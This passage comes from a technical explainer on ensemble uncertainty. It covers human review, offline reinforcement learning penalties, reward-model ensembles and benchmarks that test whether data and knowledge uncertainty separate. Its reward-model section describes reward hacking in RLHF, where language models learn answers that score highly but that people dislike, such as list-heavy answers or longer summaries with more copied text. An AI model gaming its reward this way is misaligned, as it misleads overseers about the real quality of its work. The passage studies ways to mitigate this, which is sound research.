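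*JUCAL* (2026) points out that an extra measurement lowers data uncertainty on average but can raise it in some cases. Suppose a shop knows only a visitor's age and location, and such visitors almost never buy anything. The shop can predict "no sale" with little uncertainty. If it then learns that this visitor has looked at the same product three times, the probability of a sale may rise to 40 per cent, and data uncertainty rises with it. The new prediction is still more useful than the old one, so a rise in data uncertainty after a measurement doesn't mean that the measurement was wasted.

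### Handing a case to a person

In a 2026 experiment, having people correct ambiguous items helped far more than having them correct those on which ensemble members disagreed, even though disagreement suggests that the model has more to learn. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) report the experiment in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. They studied a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food or the service, and then predicts the final label from those concepts. People can inspect and correct the concepts.

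Their model has five small prediction heads on top of one fixed language model. Knowledge uncertainty about a concept is the variance of the heads' predictions for it. Data uncertainty comes from a separate output, which is trained to predict disagreement between human annotators where disagreement labels exist. The usual split measures data uncertainty as the average entropy of the heads, so the experiment doesn't test that split directly. On restaurant reviews, the separate output had a rank correlation of up to 0.785 with how often annotators couldn't determine a concept, compared with 0.356 for the best of the other methods.

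Mukherjee and colleagues then replaced the model's predictions for the five most uncertain concepts with the correct labels and measured how much the final prediction's accuracy improved.

| Dataset | Gain from correcting disputed concepts | Gain from correcting ambiguous concepts |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2.1 points | 19.1 points |
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 6.4 points | 18.7 points |

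The experiment used stored labels in place of a human reviewer and treated them as always correct. There were only three runs, two on SST-2 and one on CEBaB. The concept labels for SST-2 came from a language model. The CEBaB result is also hard to interpret because that dataset has only four concepts, so correcting the five most uncertain would correct all of them under either rule. The evidence for the large difference therefore comes mainly from SST-2.

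Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each concept matters to the final label. They think annotators tend to disagree about concepts that strongly influence the label, while the heads tend to disagree about rare patterns that hardly affect it. This explanation is plausible because a correction improves the final prediction only if the concept was wrong and the prediction depends on it.

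A second possible explanation is that a correct label can contain information that the model's input lacks. The one-word review "Disappointing" doesn't indicate whether the food or the service was at fault. No amount of training would let the model work that out, but a label could supply it. In the value-of-information table, when all the members predict 0.5, learning which member is right is worth nothing, but learning the outcome is worth 5.

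Whether real reviewers would give the same benefit depends on what they know. Suppose a wrong call costs 10 and the model's expected cost is 5 on both the smudge and the infrared dog. A reviewer who sees only the same smudge is also wrong half the time and saves nothing, but would recognise the infrared dog and save 5. If the reviewer can phone the owner, both cases are worth sending. Doctors who can examine the patient and loan officers who can ask for another document can get extra information in a similar way. A reviewer who sees only the model's input should get the disputed cases first.

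The choice of measure also depends on the purpose of the review. Mukherjee and colleagues divided the restaurant reviews into four groups, by whether data uncertainty was above its median and whether knowledge uncertainty was above its own, and proposed a response for each group.

| Knowledge uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Proposed response | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% |
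| High | Low | Collect training data | 56.6% |
| Low | High | Human review | 85.7% |
| High | High | Decline | 65.3% |

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend human review for the ambiguous group because reasonable people may disagree about the answer, even when the model's prediction matches the recorded label. That is a good reason if someone needs to take responsibility for a judgement, as when a moderator decides whether a post is abusive. But the model was most accurate on this group, with errors in about 14% of cases, compared with 43% of the cases set aside for data collection. If the reviewers' job is to catch mistakes, these figures support sending them the cases with high knowledge uncertainty.

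## How should a system that acts treat disagreement between its models?

A robot or a trading program doesn't only make predictions. It also chooses what to do next, and that choice affects both what it learns and what can go wrong. Reinforcement learning trains such a system, called an agent, to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. The rule it uses to pick an action in each situation is its policy. Disagreement between ensemble members usually enters as a change to the reward, and the change can have either sign:

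exploration bonus: reward + λ × disagreement

pessimism penalty: reward − λ × disagreement

λ sets the size of the bonus or penalty for disagreement between the models. A bonus steers the agent toward actions whose results the models predict differently, and a penalty keeps it close to actions whose results they predict similarly.

Suppose one action always earns 5, and three ensemble members predict that an untried action will earn 2, 4 and 6. Their average is 4, with a standard deviation of 1.63. With λ = 1, the bonus raises the untried action's score to 5.63 and the penalty lowers it to 2.37, so the agent tries it only under the bonus. If each member is equally likely to be right, one trial earns 1 less than the known action on average. But there is a one-in-three chance that the untried action earns 6, in which case the agent gains 1 on every later choice. The trial is therefore worthwhile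 if more than three later choices remain and a bad result does no lasting harm.

The argument for penalizing disagreement is that planning tends to favor actions whose rewards the models overestimate. If a hundred actions all earn 0 and their predicted rewards have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking action has a predicted reward of about 2.5. An agent that can try that action soon discovers the mistake, but one that has to plan from a fixed dataset does not. Similarly, according to *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), model errors in unfamiliar states often lead to useful exploration when the agent can interact with the world, but can be harmful when it can't.

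Data uncertainty needs a different response because trying the action again doesn't remove it. An agent rewarded for total uncertainty might toss a coin forever. Whether to penalise data uncertainty depends on how much variable results matter to the user. An action that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability is as good as a steady 5 for a company that repeats it a thousand times, but perhaps not for a patient who gets one treatment. Avoiding such variation is called risk aversion, and it can be reasonable even when the agent knows the odds exactly.

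### Separate weights for the two risks

Depeweg and colleagues let the user set the two kinds of caution separately. They started with a fixed record of a running system's states and actions, and trained their Bayesian neural network to predict the next state. They then trained a policy in simulated runs to minimise

average total cost + Σₜ √(β²Kₜ + γ²Dₜ)

Here Kₜ is the knowledge uncertainty about the cost at step t, and Dₜ is the data uncertainty, both measured by variance. The policy ignores risk when β = γ = 0 and penalises the total standard deviation when the weights are equal and positive. If K is 2.67 and D is 2, as in the earlier regression example, the penalty is 2.16 when both weights are 1, 6.53 when β = 4 and γ = 0, and 5.66 when β = 0 and γ = 4.

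Depeweg and colleagues estimated the two terms on one of their tasks by drawing 50 settings of the network's weights and simulating 25 runs with each. They estimated K as the variance between the 50 average costs and D as the average variance within the groups of 25. They also show that K estimates model bias, the squared difference between the predicted and the real average cost, if the real system is a typical draw from the posterior. The weight β therefore steers the policy away from plans whose predicted cost is unreliable, and γ away from plans whose cost varies.

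That task was the industrial benchmark, a public simulator modelled on real industrial systems. The 30,000 recorded transitions came from a controller designed to keep two of the three settings between 40 and 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, which left much of the range unexplored. In an example run of the policy that ignored risk, the real costs diverged from the predicted ones after about 20 steps. With β = 4 and γ = 0, the two stayed close and the real cost was lower. Larger values of β reduced this gap further but raised the average cost. Any positive γ made the results worse.

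On a wind turbine simulator, with only about 5,000 recorded transitions, the best compromises between cost and model bias put a large weight on data uncertainty (γ = 7.5), whereas the best weight in the other system was zero. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the turbine's noisy states are those where turbulence strongly affects cost, so avoiding them helps. They could compare weights because they could test each policy on the true simulator. An operator with only recorded data would have to choose the weights in advance, probably from knowledge of how the noise affects the system.

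Weighting data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty separately also requires an accurate split between them, which depends on the approximation to the posterior. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that one common method got the split wrong even when the network reproduced its training data well. β and γ would then penalise the wrong quantities.

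### Planning with a pessimism penalty

Training an agent from a fixed dataset is called offline reinforcement learning. In MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, an ensemble of dynamics models learns to predict the next state and reward from the current state s and action a. The agent then practises inside these models with a penalised reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where r is the predicted reward and u is an estimate of the model's error.

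If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is set as the theory requires, a policy's predicted total reward differs from its true reward by at most its total penalty, P. Subtracting P from the prediction therefore gives a figure between the true reward and 2P below it. Training picks the policy with the highest such figure, so that policy is guaranteed to earn at least any other policy's true reward minus twice that other policy's penalty. For example, if one available policy earns 100 with a penalty of 10 and another earns 120 with a penalty of 30, the chosen policy earns at least 80.

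Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on twelve datasets of simulated robots, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. MOPO adds a penalty to an earlier method, MBPO, and it beat MBPO on eleven of the datasets. The largest gain was from 9.7 to 63.3, although results varied widely between runs. On the twelfth dataset, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0, while copying the recorded behaviour scored 111.9. In another test, a robot had to learn to jump from recordings of running. MOPO's total reward was 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded run.

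#### The penalty is often not disagreement

The theory requires an upper limit on the model's error, which nobody has in practice. Yu and colleagues instead use the largest noise estimate that any ensemble member outputs, so MOPO's penalty is based on the members' data uncertainty. If three members predict that a robot will move 2, 4 and 6 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty uses 0.1, although the three predicted distances have a standard deviation of 1.63.

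In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured how well several penalties ranked predictions by their true error. They tested the penalties on recordings from policies other than the one that supplied the training data, and on simulated runs in which a policy had learned to exploit the model's errors. The table gives rank correlations for two simulated robots.

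| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest noise estimate (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between members' means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The noise estimate does surprisingly well, probably because these simulators are deterministic, so the members' variances can only reflect their own errors. In a system with real noise, MOPO's penalty would also discourage actions whose results are variable but well understood. The drop for HalfCheetah is more worrying, since a penalty matters most when a policy is exploiting the model. Lu and colleagues also found that good penalties can be low far from the data, because they track the model's error more closely than unfamiliarity.

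Some successors do measure disagreement. *MOBODY* (2025) trains seven dynamics models, calculates the standard deviation of their predictions for each state variable, and uses the largest. But *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the largest noise estimate and describes it as a measure of knowledge uncertainty. Another family of methods skips the dynamics model. These methods train several networks to predict long-run reward and use the lowest prediction. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this often needs a large ensemble, and that ensembles often mix data uncertainty with knowledge uncertainty.

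#### When pessimism costs too much

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses a choice between two slot machines to show how a penalty can make an agent miss the better option. The training data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as high for the second, so with a large enough λ the agent always plays the first, even if the second pays out every time.

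Their alternative trains the agent to earn the highest average reward over all the ensemble's models, without a bonus or penalty, and lets its choices depend on what has happened so far. The agent tries the second machine briefly and then settles on the better one. It does slightly worse than the cautious agent when the second machine is worse, and much better when the second is better. It explores because it plans ahead, as in the earlier example with three later choices.

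On 33 datasets, this method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic ones and set new records on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor and therefore not worth staying close to. The comparison measured average reward in simulators, where a failed experiment does no damage. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off* tries to avoid a fixed choice between optimism and pessimism by training a range of policies from one to the other, then selecting among them state by state once the agent can interact with the world.

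### Ensembles of reward models

Language models are also trained by reinforcement learning. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. After enough training, it may produce answers that score highly but that people don't like. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation when the true quality falls as the score rises. Disagreement between several reward models might help identify such answers.

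For example, three reward models might give answer A scores of 8, 8 and 2, and give answer B 5, 5 and 5. The choice depends on how the scores are combined:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5 | A |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 | B |
| Mean minus a quarter of the variance | 4 | 5 | B |

The variance of A's scores is (4 + 4 + 16)/3 = 8, so the system chooses B if the weight on the variance is above one eighth. If each model is equally likely to be right, A is better by one point on average, and choosing B gives up that point for safety. But training selects for answers that some model overrates, so the two scores of 8 are less reliable during training.

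Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

effective reward = −b × ln(average of e^(−r/b))

where r is a model's score and b sets the caution. A very large b gives the mean, and a b close to zero gives the minimum. In between, the formula is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2b. With b = 2 it gives answer A 4.01, almost the same as the last row of the table. Removing both minus signs makes the formula optimistic, and A then gets 7.24.

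The models' scores must also be comparable. Training on pairs determines only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so one model could score every answer to that question ten points lower than the others do. The minimum across the models would then always be that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

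#### Two early experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label pairs of answers. They then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, each with a different random seed. In some experiments they reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

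The first experiment used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. This improved the final quality over the average single reward model by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Taking the minimum of the models' scores, or penalising their variance, led to no overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving far from its original behaviour. A KL weight of 0.01 was enough for ensembles that used the minimum or the variance penalty. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, and quality dropped noticeably.

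Eisenstein and colleagues tested where the variety in an ensemble should come from, using models of human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, for a total of 25 for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

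On a summarisation task, a larger reward model rated the chosen summaries above the original language model's 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model chose them, 87.3 per cent when five with shared pretraining did, and 90 per cent when five with separate pretraining did. Separate pretraining mattered more than the formula used to combine the models' scores. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

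Even the reward models in the separately pretrained ensembles shared weaknesses. After training for helpfulness, about half of the language model's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent of those in the preference data. Training for good summaries doubled their length and the amount of copied text, while training for factual accuracy made them short, with few numbers. Every reward model scored these changes highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

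The first experiment may look more favourable because its judge was a reward model that had created the training labels. It couldn't detect faults that it shared with the smaller models. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found that a judge that hadn't trained on the preference data detected more reward hacking than one that had.

Low disagreement after training is also weak evidence of safety. With noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found that disagreement grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when they optimised the mean, but only by about 20 per cent under the variance penalty. Part of that difference is the penalty's intended benefit, but a policy trained to avoid disagreement may also settle on answers that all the models overrate.

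#### What later work adds

Much of the later work reduces the computing resources an ensemble needs. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and found about the same quality as with three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which giving each member its own small set of additional weights throughout the network protected against reward hacking better than separate output layers did. In both designs, the members share most of the network, so they seem unlikely to catch the errors that ensembles of separately pretrained models couldn't.

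*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) acknowledges that all ensemble members share some failures. It also cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement between language reward models was only weakly related to their errors. They thought this was partly because all the members came from the same pretrained model.

Caution at one stage of training can also cause problems at the next, so more caution isn't always safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data can show more reward hacking when training later continues with new answers. Those models were constrained to stay close to a reference model, not penalized for disagreement, so the result isn't direct evidence against ensembles.

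*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when ensemble members disagree and also when human annotators disagree. The second reduction is a form of risk aversion. If half of readers love a joke and half hate it, better reward models won't change that, and a penalty pushes the language model towards jokes that nobody minds. This may suit a customer service system better than a system that writes comedy.

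### When to stop or ask

A penalty for disagreement makes an action less attractive, whereas with a threshold the system rules the action out or leaves the decision to someone else. MOReL uses a threshold, ending a simulated run with a large negative reward when disagreement exceeds it. Yu and colleagues argue that MOPO's soft penalty has an advantage because the agent can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground.

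A system can base its limit on how much the models disagree on familiar data. Ni and colleagues use such a limit to stop their simulated runs, with settings from 0.9 to 1. At a setting of 0.99, the limit is the value that disagreement stays below in 99 per cent of the recorded steps. Stopping a simulated run too early loses only some simulated experience, but in a working system each false alarm interrupts somebody.

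False alarms also add up over a long run. If 1 per cent of familiar steps exceed the limit, a run of 500 familiar steps has five false alarms on average. If the alarms are independent, more than 99 per cent of such runs have at least one. That share falls to 39 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent, and to about 5 per cent at 0.01 per cent. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster because neighbouring steps are similar, so fewer runs would have one than these figures suggest.

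The right limit depends on the cost of a question compared with the cost of a missed danger. Suppose 10 steps in 10,000 are dangerous, a question costs 1, and asking always prevents the harm. With invented detection rates, two limits compare as follows:

| Limit | False alarms | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
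| Low | 100 | 9 | 1 | 119 | 209 |
| High | 10 | 6 | 4 | 56 | 416 |

The low limit is better when a miss is more than 31 times as bad as a question. For a single step, the value-of-information argument from the previous section implies that the system should ask when it expects asking to prevent more harm than it causes. The operator first has to measure how often actions fail at each level of disagreement, because disagreement isn't a probability. The rule also assumes that waiting is safe, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop to wait for an answer.

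A limit on disagreement chosen for one task may be useless for another. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of disagreement depends on the task, and corrects for this with conformal calibration, which sets the limit from the ranks of scores on held-out examples. With 999 held-out examples, using the 990th smallest score as the limit gives a false alarm rate of at most 1 per cent on new examples of the same kind. The calibration does not control how many dangers the limit misses. An agent's actions can also take it to states unlike the held-out examples, so the operator needs to recalibrate after changing the policy.

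Lowering the limit on disagreement can't catch a dangerous step on which all the members agree. A system that could do serious harm therefore also needs limits that don't depend on the ensemble, such as a maximum speed or a list of actions that always require approval.

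## Do the two estimates separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice?

Responding differently to data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty makes sense only if the two estimates separate them. If the knowledge term mostly follows noise, an operator who penalises it to avoid unreliable plans will avoid noisy ones instead. The formula guarantees that the two terms add up to the total, but not that each term measures the kind of uncertainty it is meant to.

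Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, express separation as conditions that an experiment can check. Each estimate should rank inputs in the same order as the quantity it is meant to measure (true noise for the data estimate, missing knowledge for the knowledge estimate) and have little relation to the other quantity.

Rank correlation measures how closely two such orderings match. To compute the usual version, rank the inputs by each measure and take the difference d between each input's two ranks. For n inputs without ties,

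rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when the two estimates put the images in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. If five images rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one estimate and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the other, the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/120 = 0.8. Only the order matters, so a knowledge estimate that is always a tenth of the data estimate has a rank correlation of 1 with it.

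If the two estimates have a high rank correlation, they can't be both accurate and separate. Suppose the data estimate has a rank correlation of 0.9 with the true noise and 0.9 with the knowledge estimate. The knowledge estimate must then have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 × 0.9 − (1 − 0.9²) = 0.62 with the true noise.

### Stand-ins for noise and ignorance

Nobody can observe true noise or missing knowledge directly, so experiments use stand-ins. For true noise, Mucsányi and colleagues used the disagreement between people who labelled the same image, measured as the entropy of their votes. The votes came from CIFAR-10H for the small photographs and from a similar relabelling of ImageNet's test photographs.

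The test for missing knowledge mixed ordinary photographs with an equal number corrupted by damage such as blur and digital noise. The corruption was at the second of five severity levels, enough to reduce accuracy on ImageNet by 27 per cent. A good estimate of knowledge uncertainty should be higher for the corrupted photographs than for the ordinary ones, and AUROC measures how often it is.

Both stand-ins are imperfect. Many images have unanimous votes and tie at zero entropy, so even a perfect estimate of the noise would have a rank correlation below 1 with vote entropy. Some votes also reflect the labellers' own ignorance. Hofman and colleagues, whose *probly* library provides several such datasets, deliberately set this aside and treat the labelling process as part of what the model has to predict.

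Blurring a photograph makes it unfamiliar to the model, but it also removes detail, so it can add data uncertainty too. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore reused the original human votes only for the two mildest levels of corruption, because people might have voted differently on more heavily corrupted images. Corrupted images also test only one kind of knowledge uncertainty. A sharp photograph of a rare animal may be just as hard for the model, but it would count as familiar in this test because it is uncorrupted.

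### Almost the same ranking twice

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty and could run eighteen of them on ImageNet. Twelve of the nineteen produce a spread of predictions for each input, so the entropy split applies to them. The twelve include deep ensembles of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential learning. On each dataset, all the methods used the same network design, and each ran with five random seeds.

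| Rank correlation between | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| A method's data estimate and its knowledge estimate | 0.78 to 0.99 | 0.88 or more for eleven of the twelve methods |
| Human disagreement and a method's knowledge estimate | 0.45 at most | 0.39 at most |

The first row means that an image with high estimated data uncertainty nearly always had high estimated knowledge uncertainty too. Adding corrupted images, which should raise the knowledge estimate more than the data estimate, lowered the correlations only slightly on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

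Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet's training set, so knowledge uncertainty is also higher for them. The second row is an attempt to measure this unavoidable part by replacing the data estimate with human disagreement. (The knowledge estimate in this row is closely related to mutual information and measures how far the members' predictions are from their geometric average.) The result was at most 0.45, so Mucsányi and colleagues attribute the much higher figures in the first row to the formulas rather than the images.

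The comparison between the two rows isn't quite fair, though. Human votes are noisy and have many ties, and with almost every method even the best available estimate had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with them. A knowledge estimate that reaches 0.45 therefore tracks human disagreement about as well as the measures meant to track it. The real overlap between noise and ignorance could be well above 0.45, or it could be lower, because the knowledge estimate may itself contain some noise.

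#### A pair that does separate

Better evidence comes from two estimates with a rank correlation of only 0.15 on ImageNet. One is the ordinary uncertainty of a single classifier, and the other is the score from a Mahalanobis detector. At each of several layers in the network, the detector measures the distance from the image's internal representation to the nearest class average, relative to how much the training images vary in each direction. It then combines these distances into one score, using weights learned from a mixture of ordinary and corrupted images.

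The Mahalanobis score had almost no relation to human disagreement. Random numbers would also give a correlation of about zero, but the score was better than every other method at detecting corrupted images. However, it was the only method trained on corruptions of the severity used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the severity went up by one level. The result therefore shows that separate estimates are possible when the designer knows what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

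Mucsányi and colleagues suspect that the pair works because its two numbers come from different parts of the network's computation. An ensemble, by contrast, computes both terms from the same final probabilities.

#### Each term on the other's task

They also tested each term of the entropy split on the task meant for the other. The knowledge term tracked human disagreement notably well, and with almost every method, the data term detected corrupted images better than the knowledge term did.

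With boosted trees, knowledge uncertainty was usually much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The results may differ because the unfamiliar inputs in the boosted-tree tests were meaningless rows of numbers, whereas the ones here are slightly damaged photographs, some of which may really be ambiguous.

Success on one dataset also did not reliably predict success on another. The single-network method of Mukhoti and colleagues, which could distinguish clothing from digits, had the lowest AUROC on ImageNet, at 0.675. On nine of the benchmark's thirteen tasks, the rank correlation between the methods' performance on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet was below 0.5.

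### Why some correlation is built in

Neither term can exceed the total uncertainty. If the total for an image is 0.01 bits, both terms are tiny, and the image will rank near the bottom on each. The table shows six images for which the split works perfectly and assigns either 80 or 20 per cent of the total to data uncertainty.

| Image | Total (bits) | Data (bits) | Knowledge (bits) | Data rank | Knowledge rank |
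|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 6 |

The two terms differ as much as they can within each pair of images, but their rank correlation is 0.83 because the total uncertainty varies much more than its split between the two terms.

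The same thing happens with more images. Suppose there are k well-separated levels of total uncertainty, with equally many images at each, and the two terms rank the images within each level in opposite orders. The rank correlation over all the images is then about 1 − 2/k², which is 0.78 for three levels and 0.98 for ten. This range is nearly the same as the one in the benchmark. Real classifiers also produce a wide range of totals, since they are nearly certain about most images and unsure about a few.

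A correlation of 0.9 across a whole dataset therefore doesn't prove that the two terms contain the same information. The crossed tasks are stronger evidence against separation, because they compare each term with something outside the model. The correlation is still a practical problem for anyone who sets a separate threshold for each term, because most of the images that exceed one threshold will also exceed the other.

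Dividing each term by the total removes the shared scale, and the resulting shares distinguish A, C and E from B, D and F in the table. But when the total is close to zero, a tiny error in either term can change a share from 20 to 80 per cent.

### Changing one source at a time

Another way to test separation is to vary the noise or the amount of training data and see which estimate changes. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* reports three experiments of this kind. They compare deep ensembles of ten networks with the Laplace approximation, which trains one network, fits a bell-shaped distribution around its weights and draws ten sets of weights from it. The results are averages over all test inputs and three runs.

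#### More training data

In the first experiment, the training set grew from 1 to 100 per cent of the available images of handwritten digits or of CIFAR-10. The noise in the test images doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so the true data uncertainty stayed the same. Yet the data estimate started high and fell in three of the four combinations of dataset and method, all except the Laplace approximation on digits. The knowledge estimate also fell, but it was surprisingly low even for the smallest training sets, when the models made many errors.

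This can happen without any flaw in the training. Suppose the observer from the first section, who begins by treating every bias as equally likely, is given a coin with two heads, so the true noise is zero. Before the first toss, the entropy split gives him 0.72 bits of data uncertainty and 0.28 bits of knowledge uncertainty. As he learns, both estimates fall, to 0.36 and 0.05 after ten heads and to 0.07 and 0.01 after a hundred. All of his uncertainty comes from not knowing the coin's bias, but the formula counts most of it as data uncertainty because many of the biases he still considers possible would make the coin noisy.

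#### More noise

In the second experiment, the researchers increased the noise by reducing the resolution of the images, in the extreme to fewer than ten pixels, and by moving the classes of an artificial dataset closer together until they overlapped. With the deep ensembles, the estimate of data uncertainty rose as it should, but the estimate of knowledge uncertainty stayed low and nearly flat, even when accuracy collapsed.

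The paper counts the flat knowledge estimate as a fault, since added noise should make the problem harder for a model of fixed size to learn and so increase its knowledge uncertainty. But separation also requires that the knowledge estimate stay the same when noise is added, so this experiment supports the split more than the other two do. The Laplace approximation on digits did worse. At the lowest resolutions, its knowledge estimate rose, while its data estimate stayed small and fell between the last two steps.

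#### Unfamiliar shapes

In the third experiment, the models learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and were then given two kinds of difficult input. Almost-square rectangles are ambiguous, so they should raise the data estimate. Irregular polygons with three to five corners belong to neither class, so they should raise the knowledge estimate.

| Method | Near-squares | Polygons |
|---|---|---|
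| Deep ensemble | Mostly data uncertainty rose | Both rose |
| Laplace approximation | Mostly knowledge uncertainty rose | Almost only knowledge uncertainty rose |

The Laplace approximation's estimates seem right for the polygons, but they were nearly the same for the near-squares, so the method did not distinguish the two cases. The deep ensemble's estimates did differ between them, although it counted part of the knowledge uncertainty about polygons as data uncertainty. For the polygons, the Laplace approximation's total uncertainty was also about five times the ensemble's.

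The deep ensembles' data estimates also fell considerably when each member had more capacity, as Christensen and colleagues later found with larger image classifiers.

### Newer tests

The benchmark that accompanies *probly* covers many more methods than these experiments, but it mostly measures how useful the estimates are, not whether they are separate. Hofman and colleagues used total uncertainty to choose which ImageNet images to leave unclassified as likely errors, and found that a single network was highly competitive. They used knowledge uncertainty to detect photographs of textures and of plants and animals unlike those in ImageNet, and a deep ensemble clearly beat the single network. Evidential methods did badly on both tasks.

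Those results support using knowledge uncertainty to flag very unfamiliar inputs. They don't show that the two estimates separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because a knowledge estimate that included some data noise could still flag a photograph of a brick wall. The benchmark uses human votes to check whether a predicted range of probabilities contains the observed share of votes, not whether the data term follows human disagreement.

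One demonstration in the same paper does show the two estimates changing independently. A random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, learned from examples one at a time, and partway through, the inputs jumped to a new region. The knowledge estimate rose briefly, then fell as the forest learned from more examples in that region. The data estimate rose and stayed high because the labels there were noisy. The two estimates are supposed to behave this way, but this is only one illustrative case, and Hofman and colleagues present their case studies as examples to be followed up, not as thorough tests.

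#### Brain scans

An ensemble can also be useful when nobody knows which kind of uncertainty it has measured. In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026) studied an ensemble of five programs that outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The programs were much more varied than the networks of a deep ensemble. Two were neural networks, three matched a scan to labelled examples, and the five had learned from different groups of patients. Combining three of the programs was as accurate as combining all five.

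For each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), the researchers computed the variance of the three programs' outputs, their mutual information and the entropy of their average. Adding these measures up over a scan identified gross failures, which a hospital could send to an expert. The uncertainty also rose with the severity of blurring in scans of 100 volunteers, taken while they lay still, nodded five times or nodded ten times.

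A blurred scan is both noisier and less familiar, so this result can't show whether each measure tracks its own source of uncertainty. The disagreement may also come from how experts define where the hippocampus ends. They use several protocols, and programs that learned different ones would outline it differently even on a perfect scan. But a hospital doesn't need to distinguish these causes to decide which outlines to check.

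### Calibrating both terms

Temperature scaling, the standard way to correct an ensemble's confidence after training, can't fix a bad balance between the two terms. It divides the scores of the averaged prediction by a constant before softmax turns them into probabilities, using the constant that gives the best predictions on held-out examples. A constant above 1 makes every prediction less confident, and one below 1 makes every prediction more confident, so no single constant can correct an ensemble that is too cautious on familiar inputs and too confident on unfamiliar ones.

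*JUCAL* uses two constants. If fₘ stands for member m's scores and f̄ for the average of all the members' scores, the adjusted scores are

[f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁

The first constant, c₁, is a temperature shared by all members and mainly changes the data uncertainty. The second, c₂, scales the members' disagreement, meaning how far their scores are from their average. Softmax then turns each member's adjusted scores into probabilities, which the ensemble averages. The method tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair with the lowest average negative log-likelihood on the labels of held-out examples.

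The example below has two members and two classes, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3. A member's score is how much it favours "dog" over "cat".

| Input | Scores before | Average probability before | Scores after | Average probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.9 and 2.1 | 0.88 | 1.7 and 2.3 | 0.88 |
| Unfamiliar | 1 and 3 | 0.84 | −1 and 5 | 0.63 |

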